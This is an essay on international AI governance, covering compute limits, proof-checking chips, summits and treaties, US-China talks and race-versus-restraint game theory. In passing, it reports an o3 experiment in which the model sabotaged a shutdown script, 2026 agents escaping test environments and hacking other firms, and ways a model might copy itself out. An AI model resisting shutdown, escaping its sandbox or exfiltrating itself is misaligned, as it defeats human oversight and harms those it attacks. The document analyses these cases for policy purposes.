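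| Years of better methods | Training compute needed | Time at 40% utilisation | Time on Scher and colleagues' assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 5 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 20 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 7 months | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 3 weeks | 9 days |

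Even the first row overstates the protection. A developer who waited a year and a half for better methods and then trained for 11 months would finish in about two and a half years, half the time of one who started at once. To preserve the five-year delay, the council would have to cut the limit on unmonitored clusters to about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers. This is the strongest practical argument for restricting research, though doing so would be unpopular.

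The limit for further training of models that existed before the agreement is stricter, at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. An unmonitored cluster running at 40% utilisation could reach it in six months, even with today's training methods. Passing either limit would break the agreement but would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, because Scher and colleagues set both below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous. That safety margin depends on training methods staying much as they were in 2025.

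### Russell's chips that demand a proof

Russell would rather prevent forbidden computing than look for it afterwards. A computer normally runs whatever software it receives unless a virus scanner blocks it. The chips Russell proposed would instead require a proof of safety before running any software.

The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the mid-1990s. They wanted an operating system to run small programs from strangers, such as filters for network traffic, without letting them damage anything. It works in three steps:

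1. The computer's owner publishes a rule, such as which parts of the memory a program may use.
2. The programmer supplies the program with a formal proof that it obeys the rule.
3. The computer works out from the program what the proof has to establish, then checks it line by line. If a line fails, the program doesn't run.

Checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it is very hard, just as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one.

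This is also why the method needs no central authority. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, so each chip can check it independently. A web browser, by contrast, accepts a site because a recognised organisation has vouched for it, and anyone who deceives or bribes that organisation can obtain a false certificate. Russell values the lack of a central authority because no single body would control what the world's computers may run. But somebody still has to choose the rule and build it into the chips, which would give them considerable power. Rival states would also have to inspect each other's chip factories to make sure that the chips refuse to run programs without a valid proof.

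The unsolved problem is how to define what must be proved. A rule against helping terrorists concerns meanings and intentions, which nobody knows how to express in formal logic, whereas a rule about memory concerns things a chip can detect directly. Even with a precise rule, the proof would be extremely difficult, because a large neural network's behaviour depends on billions or trillions of parameters set by training. The code that runs the network is fairly short and repeats the same kinds of arithmetic, so proving that it uses memory correctly does little to establish how the model will behave.

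In 2017 researchers at Stanford proved safety properties of neural networks designed to help drones avoid collisions, each with 300 artificial neurons. Frontier models are much larger, and "do no harm" is much harder to define than "turn left when an aircraft approaches from the right". AI's rapid progress in mathematics may make proofs easier to find, but it doesn't settle which statement to prove.

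Some of Russell's red lines are more promising. To stop a model from copying itself, engineers might prove that the software around it never sends its parameters to another machine. The proof would be about ordinary code, so they would not need to understand how the model works. It would not rule out the model persuading a person to make the copy.

Russell has consulted specialists in chip design, internet architecture, computer security and formal proof, and told the January 2026 session that they were "reasonably optimistic". There is more reason for optimism about the hardware than about the proofs. He also said that training "a giant black box with 10 trillion parameters" may not be a feasible way to build AI if people insist on guarantees. On that view, chips that rejected today's frontier models would be working as intended. For governments that want to keep using those models, his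 proposal would therefore be much more drastic than an inspection scheme.

### How long would adequate verification take?

Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research and development. Another group estimated that year that chip features able to withstand a state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress, so they counted the two to five years from then. Adding the features to existing chips might take another one or two years, so the work would be finished between late 2028 and late 2032.

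Work has picked up since. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers developing the technology. In November 2026 Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study of how their countries could check each other's claims. They divide the methods into those based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They found that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements both sides could accept will need further research and testing.

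David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The author disclaims expertise, but the draft by Scher and colleagues would also lead to shutdowns, because it requires chips to be switched off wherever inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing. States could already check that a known data centre is shut down, but they can't yet check with much confidence that a running one is doing only what the agreement allows. Better tools would therefore mainly make an agreement less burdensome.

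In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that the most robust course was to stop building AI chips and the factories that make them. He considers technical verification more complicated and less robust, and thinks there may be only a few years in which to act. A closed factory is easier to check than a working data centre. But existing chips would keep running, so states would still have to find and monitor them, and everyone would lose the benefits of new chips.

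Naci Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, expects that being able to verify compliance won't be enough to persuade states to stop accelerating AI development. He still wants engineers to develop the verification tools in advance, in case leaders come to see the danger when little time is left.

An agreement that began with costly inspections might also end before the secure chip features were ready. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development during which computing power keeps growing, so a secret project would need less and less time to catch up with the most advanced existing systems. The pause holds only while the monitoring needed to deter such a project costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, that lasts just under 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring helps extend it to nearly 32 months.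 These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but even the longer period would be too short if the chip features took five years to develop.

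## How far have states got?

By December 2026, states had met often and signed many documents, but they had not agreed to let foreign inspectors into data centres. To achieve Russell's aim that only safe systems get built anywhere, an agreement would have to be legally binding, include both the United States and China, and let outsiders check that the parties comply.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

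The British government hosted the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration in which they warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised little more than to share research and meet again. The summit's most practical result came on the second day, when a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before release.

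In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU promised to work out when an AI system's abilities would pose a severe risk. The United States was among them, but China took part in the ministers' meeting without signing. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China, went further than the governments. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This comes close to the burden of proof that Russell wants, except that each company sets its own limit and judges its own evidence.

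France renamed the next meeting the AI Action Summit and gave much of it to investment and jobs. About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing statement in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The British government objected that the text was vague about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

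India's AI Impact Summit, where Russell introduced his panel in February 2026, focused on access and development. More than 80 countries, this time including both the United States and China, signed the declaration. It was easy to sign because it contained no concrete commitments and mostly listed voluntary projects. At the summit, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

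G7 leaders also gave safety less attention. Officials updated the Hiroshima reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention the process in any of the texts they adopted at Évian in June, according to Tanner and colleagues. They did call for age-appropriate chatbots for children and joint action against AI-generated sexual abuse material, both problems that voters can already see.

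Safety received less emphasis partly because more countries took part. Before the UN's own meeting on AI in July 2026, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A government with no large data centre of its own is more immediately worried about missing out on AI than about losing control of it.

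Russell himself has supported a broader agenda. In March 2026 he signed *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a statement published by The Elders, a group of former world leaders, which calls for AI safety to cover social, political and economic effects as well. The signatories reject the claim that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety, and they give the UN an essential role. A broader agenda attracts more governments but leaves their diplomats less time to discuss who may build which AI systems.

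### The treaty that exists

States have concluded one treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its framework convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Negotiations took about two years, much less than those for the NPT. Parties must ensure that activities involving AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks, give people a way to complain, and consider whether to ban particular uses.

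The convention binds only states that ratify it. The United States helped negotiate it and signed on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. China did not take part in the negotiations.

Even if both countries joined, the convention would leave out most of what worries Russell. National defence is outside its scope, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train an extremely dangerous model before most of the duties applied. The convention might cover the 2026 tests in which agents escaped their test environments and hacked other firms, but a government would learn that only after the break-in.

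Each party can also choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or to deal with them in some other way. Parties report to one another on what they have done, much as governments do under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and there are no international inspectors.

### Geneva, Shanghai and Washington

In the summer of 2026, governments set up three larger structures within about a month. They differ in purpose and in who runs them.

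The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. António Guterres said later that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The UN's scientific panel presented its findings, but the Dialogue makes no rules. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

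Less than two weeks after the Geneva meeting, 29 countries, including China, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed the organisation a year earlier, and it will probably be based in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a platform for countries to cooperate more closely on innovation. An agreement to found an organisation can be legally binding without requiring any member to make its AI safer.

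The American group, Pax Silica, deals with supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration and had 24 signatories after its second summit, in June 2026. At that summit the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth, but neither the statement nor the declaration is about safety.

Pax Silica could still matter for safety because it may produce records like those that inspectors of an AI treaty would need. The State Department has offered funding for a platform that would certify where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from and speed them through customs, beginning with a pilot at Panama's ports. The platform's aim is commercial, but most plans for verifying an AI treaty depend on knowing where advanced chips are. The Netherlands, home of ASML, has joined Pax Silica, and Taiwan, home of TSMC,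 has endorsed its principles.

James Görgen, an adviser at Brazil's development ministry, thinks that China is filling a vacuum. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, contrasts the new organisation in Shanghai with an American approach made up of presidential orders and proposals from company heads. He describes three such proposals from June and July:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted compulsory outside testing, with legal power to block a release.
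- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded body to receive models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an American-led international forum to set standards and make access to AI depend on following them.

Görgen is right that these plans come from the companies that governments would be regulating. But in praising the Chinese alternative, he overlooks that the United States isn't a member, so the organisation can't set terms for the companies with the strongest public models. Altman's forum would have the opposite problem, because China has little reason to accept standards set in Washington.

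### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly also adopted two AI resolutions without a vote that year, one led by the United States and the other by China.

US and Chinese leaders resumed contact under President Trump. In Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A Chinese spokesman said the two countries needed to work together to develop and govern the technology. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from the specialist forum DigiChina, called the promise of the new channels uncertain. By July, officials were planning the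 first US-China AI talks of Trump's presidency for September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

The September visit produced the most useful result so far. The US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

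Such a channel could help if, for example, an agent run by an American company broke into a Chinese bank and the Chinese government needed to find out quickly whether it was facing an attack or an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear weapons. They set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that risked detonating a nuclear weapon. The 1971 agreement was more demanding, because a hotline alone leaves each government to decide whether to report an accident.

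The encryption discovery in December was an early opportunity to use the channel. Less than ten weeks after announcing the channel, the American government had told Britain about the discovery through classified channels, but there is no public sign that it told China. Officials might reply that an unexploited weakness is not an incident, but they would then need another way to warn each other about dangers that haven't yet done harm.

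The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which makes later statements harder to interpret. After the two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but they did not define it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He may have meant systems far beyond human ability, which is the danger Russell describes, or AI in general.

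At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They had differed in much the same way at the White House in September, to judge by the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). BigGo Finance reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails". The trade talks covered about $60 billion of tariff reductions, but the guardrails had no comparable detail. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on advanced AI chip exports.

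The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a more specific understanding, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

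Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the nuclear understanding of 2024, but its wording is weaker. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour from a computer's list is involved in the decision but has little control over it. The understanding also would not affect a civilian laboratory training a dangerous model.

### A framework within a year

Three days before Xi arrived at the White House, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published the appeal *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They pointed to recent AI systems that had got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined the appeal when it came out (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026).

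A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission as having joined the call. According to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the leaders asked for compulsory testing of frontier models and shared incident reporting, and raised the possibility of a UN-backed institution to oversee the models. This was much closer to what Russell wants than anything signed at the four summits, but neither the United States nor China joined.

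Trump preferred to deal with the companies directly. The same month, he brought executives together to sign an agreement mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

President Macron tried to get governments and companies to sign the same text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November. Its signatories accept a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe, secure and widely available. The first to sign were six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. They promised to have mechanisms for shutting systems down, to share alerts about serious incidents, and to allow outside testing "where appropriate".

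*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak. The criticism is fair, because the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk and lets each company decide when testing is appropriate. Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed at the launch. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had joined.

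He was speaking by video to a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. The UN and Barbados had called it because many countries lacked the capacity to respond to the risks. At that year's General Assembly, 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

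Guterres used the summit to ask for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to develop it within a year and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he made the same comparisons as Russell, telling the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account.

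A year is very little time. Of the nuclear agreements, only the two conventions that followed Chernobyl were ready in less than a year, and they required little of the states that signed. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade states. The New York session of the Global Dialogue is an obvious place to start, but at Bridgetown Guterres asked states only to "begin discussions", and no government has to accept the result.

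### What middle powers can do on their own

According to figures that Tanner and colleagues cite, the United States and China together have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Even a perfect treaty among all the other countries would cover only the remaining tenth or so, so those countries' governments have to influence developers based elsewhere.

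Some states are building the necessary expertise. Malaysia led the creation of the ASEAN AI Safety Network when it chaired the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in 2025. The network is meant to strengthen national institutions and coordinate them across the region. Gobind Singh Deo, the Malaysian minister who complained about standards that no agency could enforce, told the New Delhi panel that the network also needed lasting institutions and resources, according to Digital Watch.

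At the same meeting, Sangbu Kim of the World Bank recommended that poorer countries join large technology companies in exercises that simulate attacks. The OECD is collecting open-source tools for testing AI systems in a public catalogue. These efforts would help more governments tell whether a company's assurances were true, but they don't restrain frontier laboratories.

Britain will have a chance to bring the two leaders together when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that it could use the position to seek global guardrails against loss of control, but needs the United States and China to agree. Both belong to the G20, and in 2019 the group's leaders, including Trump and Xi, set a small precedent by endorsing non-binding AI principles drawn from the OECD's. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block anything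 stronger.

Britain has had more success with companies. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the firms that agreed in early December 2026 to the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that holds conferences on transatlantic relations, drafted them after King Charles invited the participants to Scotland. Companies had already made safety promises at Seoul and, in some cases, in the Paris Call. They risk little by signing another pledge while they still judge for themselves whether they have kept it.

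Access to markets gives governments stronger leverage. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before selling in a market. The EU already has legal powers of this kind.

If the leading companies together earned $100 billion a year, a quarter of it from a coalition of countries, refusing the coalition's terms for market access would cost them $25 billion a year. Outside tests and incident reports would cost far less, so the companies would probably accept them. But they might refuse to pause development for six months, because a company that expects to win the prize Russell describes would value its lead at more than $25 billion. Governments that use market access as leverage are therefore more likely to get information and testing than a limit on what companies build.

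The leverage also depends on the size of the market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed at Bridgetown that a company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of sale. Her country is too small to impose one alone, but a group of Caribbean or African states might be able to. The switch would protect a government from a faulty model in its own offices, but it would not stop an agent in a foreign data centre from attacking the bank.

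Countries also depend on American AI. Görgen writes that in June 2026 an American executive order pulled a frontier model off the world market. A country that relies on American AI has to consider that risk before it threatens to exclude an American company. This is one reason some researchers want middle powers to build their own systems. The *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) suggests they share the cost of early training and concentrate on reliability, because high-value industries will want AI they can control.

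### Does any of this restrain a developer?

A sceptic can point out that three years of summits have not stopped any training run. The companies kept building more capable systems after signing the Seoul commitments, and their agents later broke into other firms' computers. The EU can punish such failures, but its power to do so comes from its own law and market, not the summits. If loss of control begins inside an American or Chinese laboratory, an appeal from Finland or Barbados will not stop it.

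Supporters of this diplomacy reasonably answer that governments can quickly make a voluntary text binding, as they did with the IAEA's reporting guidelines after Chernobyl. Governments that had spent 2027 working on common tests and incident reports would have a similar text to use after a serious AI accident, and their officials would know whom to call.

This answer is convincing for reporting and testing, where drafts already exist, but much less so for limits on development. No text that governments have signed contains a threshold for training compute, a procedure for a pause or a role for inspectors, so after an accident they would have to begin with proposals from researchers. The answer also depends on governments having time to negotiate after the accident.

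| Step | Binding? | US and China? | Outside checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | No | Both | None |
| Seoul statements, May 2024 | No | US only | None |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | For states that ratify | US signed but has not ratified; China outside | Parties report to one another |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | China only | None |
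| Pax Silica, December 2025 | No | US only | None for AI safety |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | No | Both | None |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | No | Both | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Founds an organisation | China only | None announced |
| Finnish and Norwegian call, September 2026 | No | Neither | Proposed |
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | No | Both | None |
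| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | Neither at launch | Testing "where appropriate" |
| Shenzhen understandings, November 2026 | No | Both | None |

The most specific demands come from governments of countries that don't lead AI development. The only agreements that both the United States and China have accepted are general statements and arrangements for further talks. The country missing from the stronger texts has varied. China didn't sign at Seoul and the United States didn't sign at Paris, which suggests that their positions can change with the government in office and the subject of the meeting.

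The clearest advance is direct contact between the United States and China. In 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration with 26 other countries, and by late 2026 their presidents were discussing AI with each other and had agreed on a channel for incidents. This progress has been slow compared with that of the technology. If the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete doubled at the rates the UN's scientific panel reports, those tasks would have become about 40 to 600 times longer in the 37 months after the declaration.

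## What stands in the way, and can it be overcome?

Governments have moved slowly partly because each fears what would happen if it held back alone. President Trump told reporters in July 2026 that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period", according to GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). In that piece, GCSP's director, Thomas Greminger, replies that no responsible country wants a catastrophe, and that a shared instinct for survival can lead even rivals to cooperate. A simple calculation shows when each man would be right.

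### When does racing pay?

Suppose two rival states must each choose whether to hold back or race to build the most powerful AI. The points below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A restrains | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| State A races | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Russell sees a prisoner's dilemma between the AI companies. If company B holds back, company A gets a payoff of 10 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 3, when each could have had 6 if both had held back.

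The table leaves out the risk that racing causes a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would lower each state's payoff by 100, whichever state caused it. If one state's racing has a probability *r* of causing a catastrophe, racing alone gives that state an average payoff of 10 − 100*r*. When *r* is above 4%, this is less than the 6 it would get from mutual restraint, so each state does better to hold back if the other does.

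Restraint is harder to justify when a rival is already racing, because the rival's project endangers A whatever A does. If A joins the race, it gains 3 points but adds to the risk, so holding back is better only if A's joining would raise the chance of catastrophe by more than 3 percentage points.

| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Racing alone | Left behind | Both racing | Best answer to restraint | Best answer to racing |
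|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10 | 0 | 3 | Race | Race |
| 2% | 3% | 8 | −2 | 0 | Race | Race |
| 5% | 7% | 5 | −5 | −4 | Restrain | Race |
| 5% | 10% | 5 | −5 | −7 | Restrain | Restrain |

With risks of 5% and 7%, each state should do whatever it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone, so a hunter who doubts his partner goes after a rabbit. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argue in Fortune (2026) that competition over AI looks more like a stag hunt than a race.

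The outcome then depends on trust, though strong evidence of danger can make up for weak trust. With the table's risks of 5% for one racer and 7% for two, A does better by restraining if it thinks B is more likely than not to restrain too. If those risks were 10% and 12%, a one-in-seven chance that B would restrain would be enough.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result with a more general model. A country that races while its rival holds back might raise its chance of building AGI first from 50% to 80%. If coming first were worth 20 points more than coming second, racing would gain the country 6 points on average, so it would be tempted to race unless the shared risk did it more than 6 points of harm. They assume that a second racer adds no further risk, so in their model a country whose rival is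 racing always does best by racing too. They acknowledge that dropping this assumption would change the game.

They also model countries that choose each year whether to cooperate, until one of them builds AGI. Cooperation is easier to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive within the next year, provided that steady development brings greater benefits in the meantime, because a country that breaks the agreement stands to lose years of those benefits. As AGI gets closer, a country has less to lose by breaking the agreement and the prize is nearer, which is another reason to start early.

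In November 2026, Martin and Kelly called mutual restraint "the rational choice for each state". If the risk of catastrophe is 5% when one state races and 10% when both do, restraint is each state's best choice whatever the other does. If the risks are 5% and 7%, restraint is best only if each state expects the other to restrain itself, which is how Wagman sees the actual situation. Nobody has measured how much danger a second racer adds. It might add a lot, since two hurried projects have two chances to go wrong and each has less time for tests. But the level of risk needed to make restraint the best choice falls as the damage from a catastrophe grows. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000 points, restraint would be the best response to restraint at a risk of just 0.4%.

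### The case for winning

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg think the United States should race. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they argue that China favours limits on AI because it intends to cheat. They expect that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't. They also say China is behind in models and chips, so it gains from anything that slows the leader.

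They add that inspectors would have nothing to count, since the same model can write both a legal brief and a fraudulent email. They would instead deny China advanced chips, the tools to make them and access to cloud computing. They cite estimates that the West's advantage in such goods has a half-life of five to ten years, and think good policy could make it ten.

Anthropic shares part of this view. One of its executives, Chhabra (2025), told the Senate that access to advanced chips was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk in 2025 that if the United States and China were evenly matched, there would be "basically nothing preventing both sides" from pushing on. On this view, a comfortable lead would let American companies be careful.

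Dodge and Hochberg give historical examples that are weaker than they look. They acknowledge that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and lacked the will to act, which supports enforcement more than racing. The Soviet Union did cheat on a huge scale under the Biological Weapons Convention, but that treaty has no inspectors.

Their larger difficulty is loss of control. They report a 2025 experiment in which, in 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. It did so in seven of 100 runs even when the testers had told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that AI systems are developing, in lay terms, "a mind of their own", and then recommend moving as quickly as possible. Speed may ensure that America is first, but it doesn't help anyone control what America builds. Russell said in Shanghai in 2025 that AI that people can trust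 to act safely is "the only technology that has value" (Jin, 2025, *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*).

A lead could still help if it gave enough time for safety work, but Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that it would. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead. He is probably right about the lead, since the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind, but how long the safety work would take is much less certain.

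Racing could also provoke a rival to attack. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China would rationally see an American project as a threat to its existence, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. China might then attack the project before it succeeded. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that this danger arises even if such an advantage is technically impossible, as long as China believes it is possible. They suggest that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries. This promise is hard to make credible, because a government can change its mind once it has the AI.

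Amodei and an article in Lawfare draw opposite conclusions from a close race. The article argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the two countries are, because both would get transformative AI at about the same time and the balance of power would survive. The two views are compatible, since Amodei predicts what the countries would do and the article recommends what they should do. Amodei also makes an exception for "very strong evidence of danger", which would change the game in the table.

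### Distrust on both sides

Chinese critics have their own reasons to doubt American calls for safety. After Anthropic published its paper, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) complained that the company had advised Washington to slow China down instead of advocating dialogue. In July the company asked for tighter export controls and said that Chinese rivals were closing the gap by training on the outputs of American models without permission (Seth, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, 2026).

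Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote in a September blog post that he would rather not build systems that will soon do his job better than he can. But he thought other companies would build them anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (translated in Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He particularly didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. The post is one engineer's opinion, not Beijing's policy, but it went viral, and his reasoning is the same as the American argument for racing.

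Any agreement must therefore address the countries' relative positions. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. American hawks will reject equality. Both countries might accept a shared limit that neither has reached yet, because the leader would stop there first and the follower could catch up but not go past it. The United States would be giving up something valuable, and would agree only if it believed going further was dangerous.

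University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) proposes a more modest approach, arguing that the United States can gain from cooperation on safety without trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing down. This is true of accident reports and emergency contacts, since the United States would lose little if China proved unreliable, but these measures leave the incentive to race unchanged.

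### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

Opponents of regulation often say that American rules would let China win. According to Stellar Moments, Russell replied in January 2026 that "China has maybe the strictest AI regulation in the world" and that the whole debate is therefore "sort of misplaced".

Chinese rules are strict about what the public sees. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to people in China have had to keep out content that undermines state power. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. But these rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, and they don't limit how capable a model a company may train.

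There is some evidence of wider concern. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in July 2026 whose participants said Chinese AI law includes the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk used in international safety reports. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of AGI.

Russell's reply therefore refutes the claim that a country with strict AI rules can't compete, since Chinese companies make the world's best open-weight models under China's rules. It doesn't address the fear that an American limit on frontier training would let China catch up, because China has no known equivalent limit. Resolving that worry would require an agreement covering both countries, which Russell already wants.

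China's government has also shown that it can restrain its own companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling more than $34 billion of shares two days before trading was due to begin. A government able to do that could stop a training run if it wanted to. Dodge and Hochberg would answer that Beijing won't want to, but that depends on its interests, which other countries can influence.

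### Military value and secrecy

Armed forces have good reasons to want frontier AI. Dodge and Hochberg note that by April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, the oldest dating back 27 years. The company had earlier disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its software to try to spy on about 30 organisations. AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and about four of the attempts succeeded.

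A company that tries to limit military use of its models may lose the work. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the Pentagon then cut its use of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. In June, President Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products.

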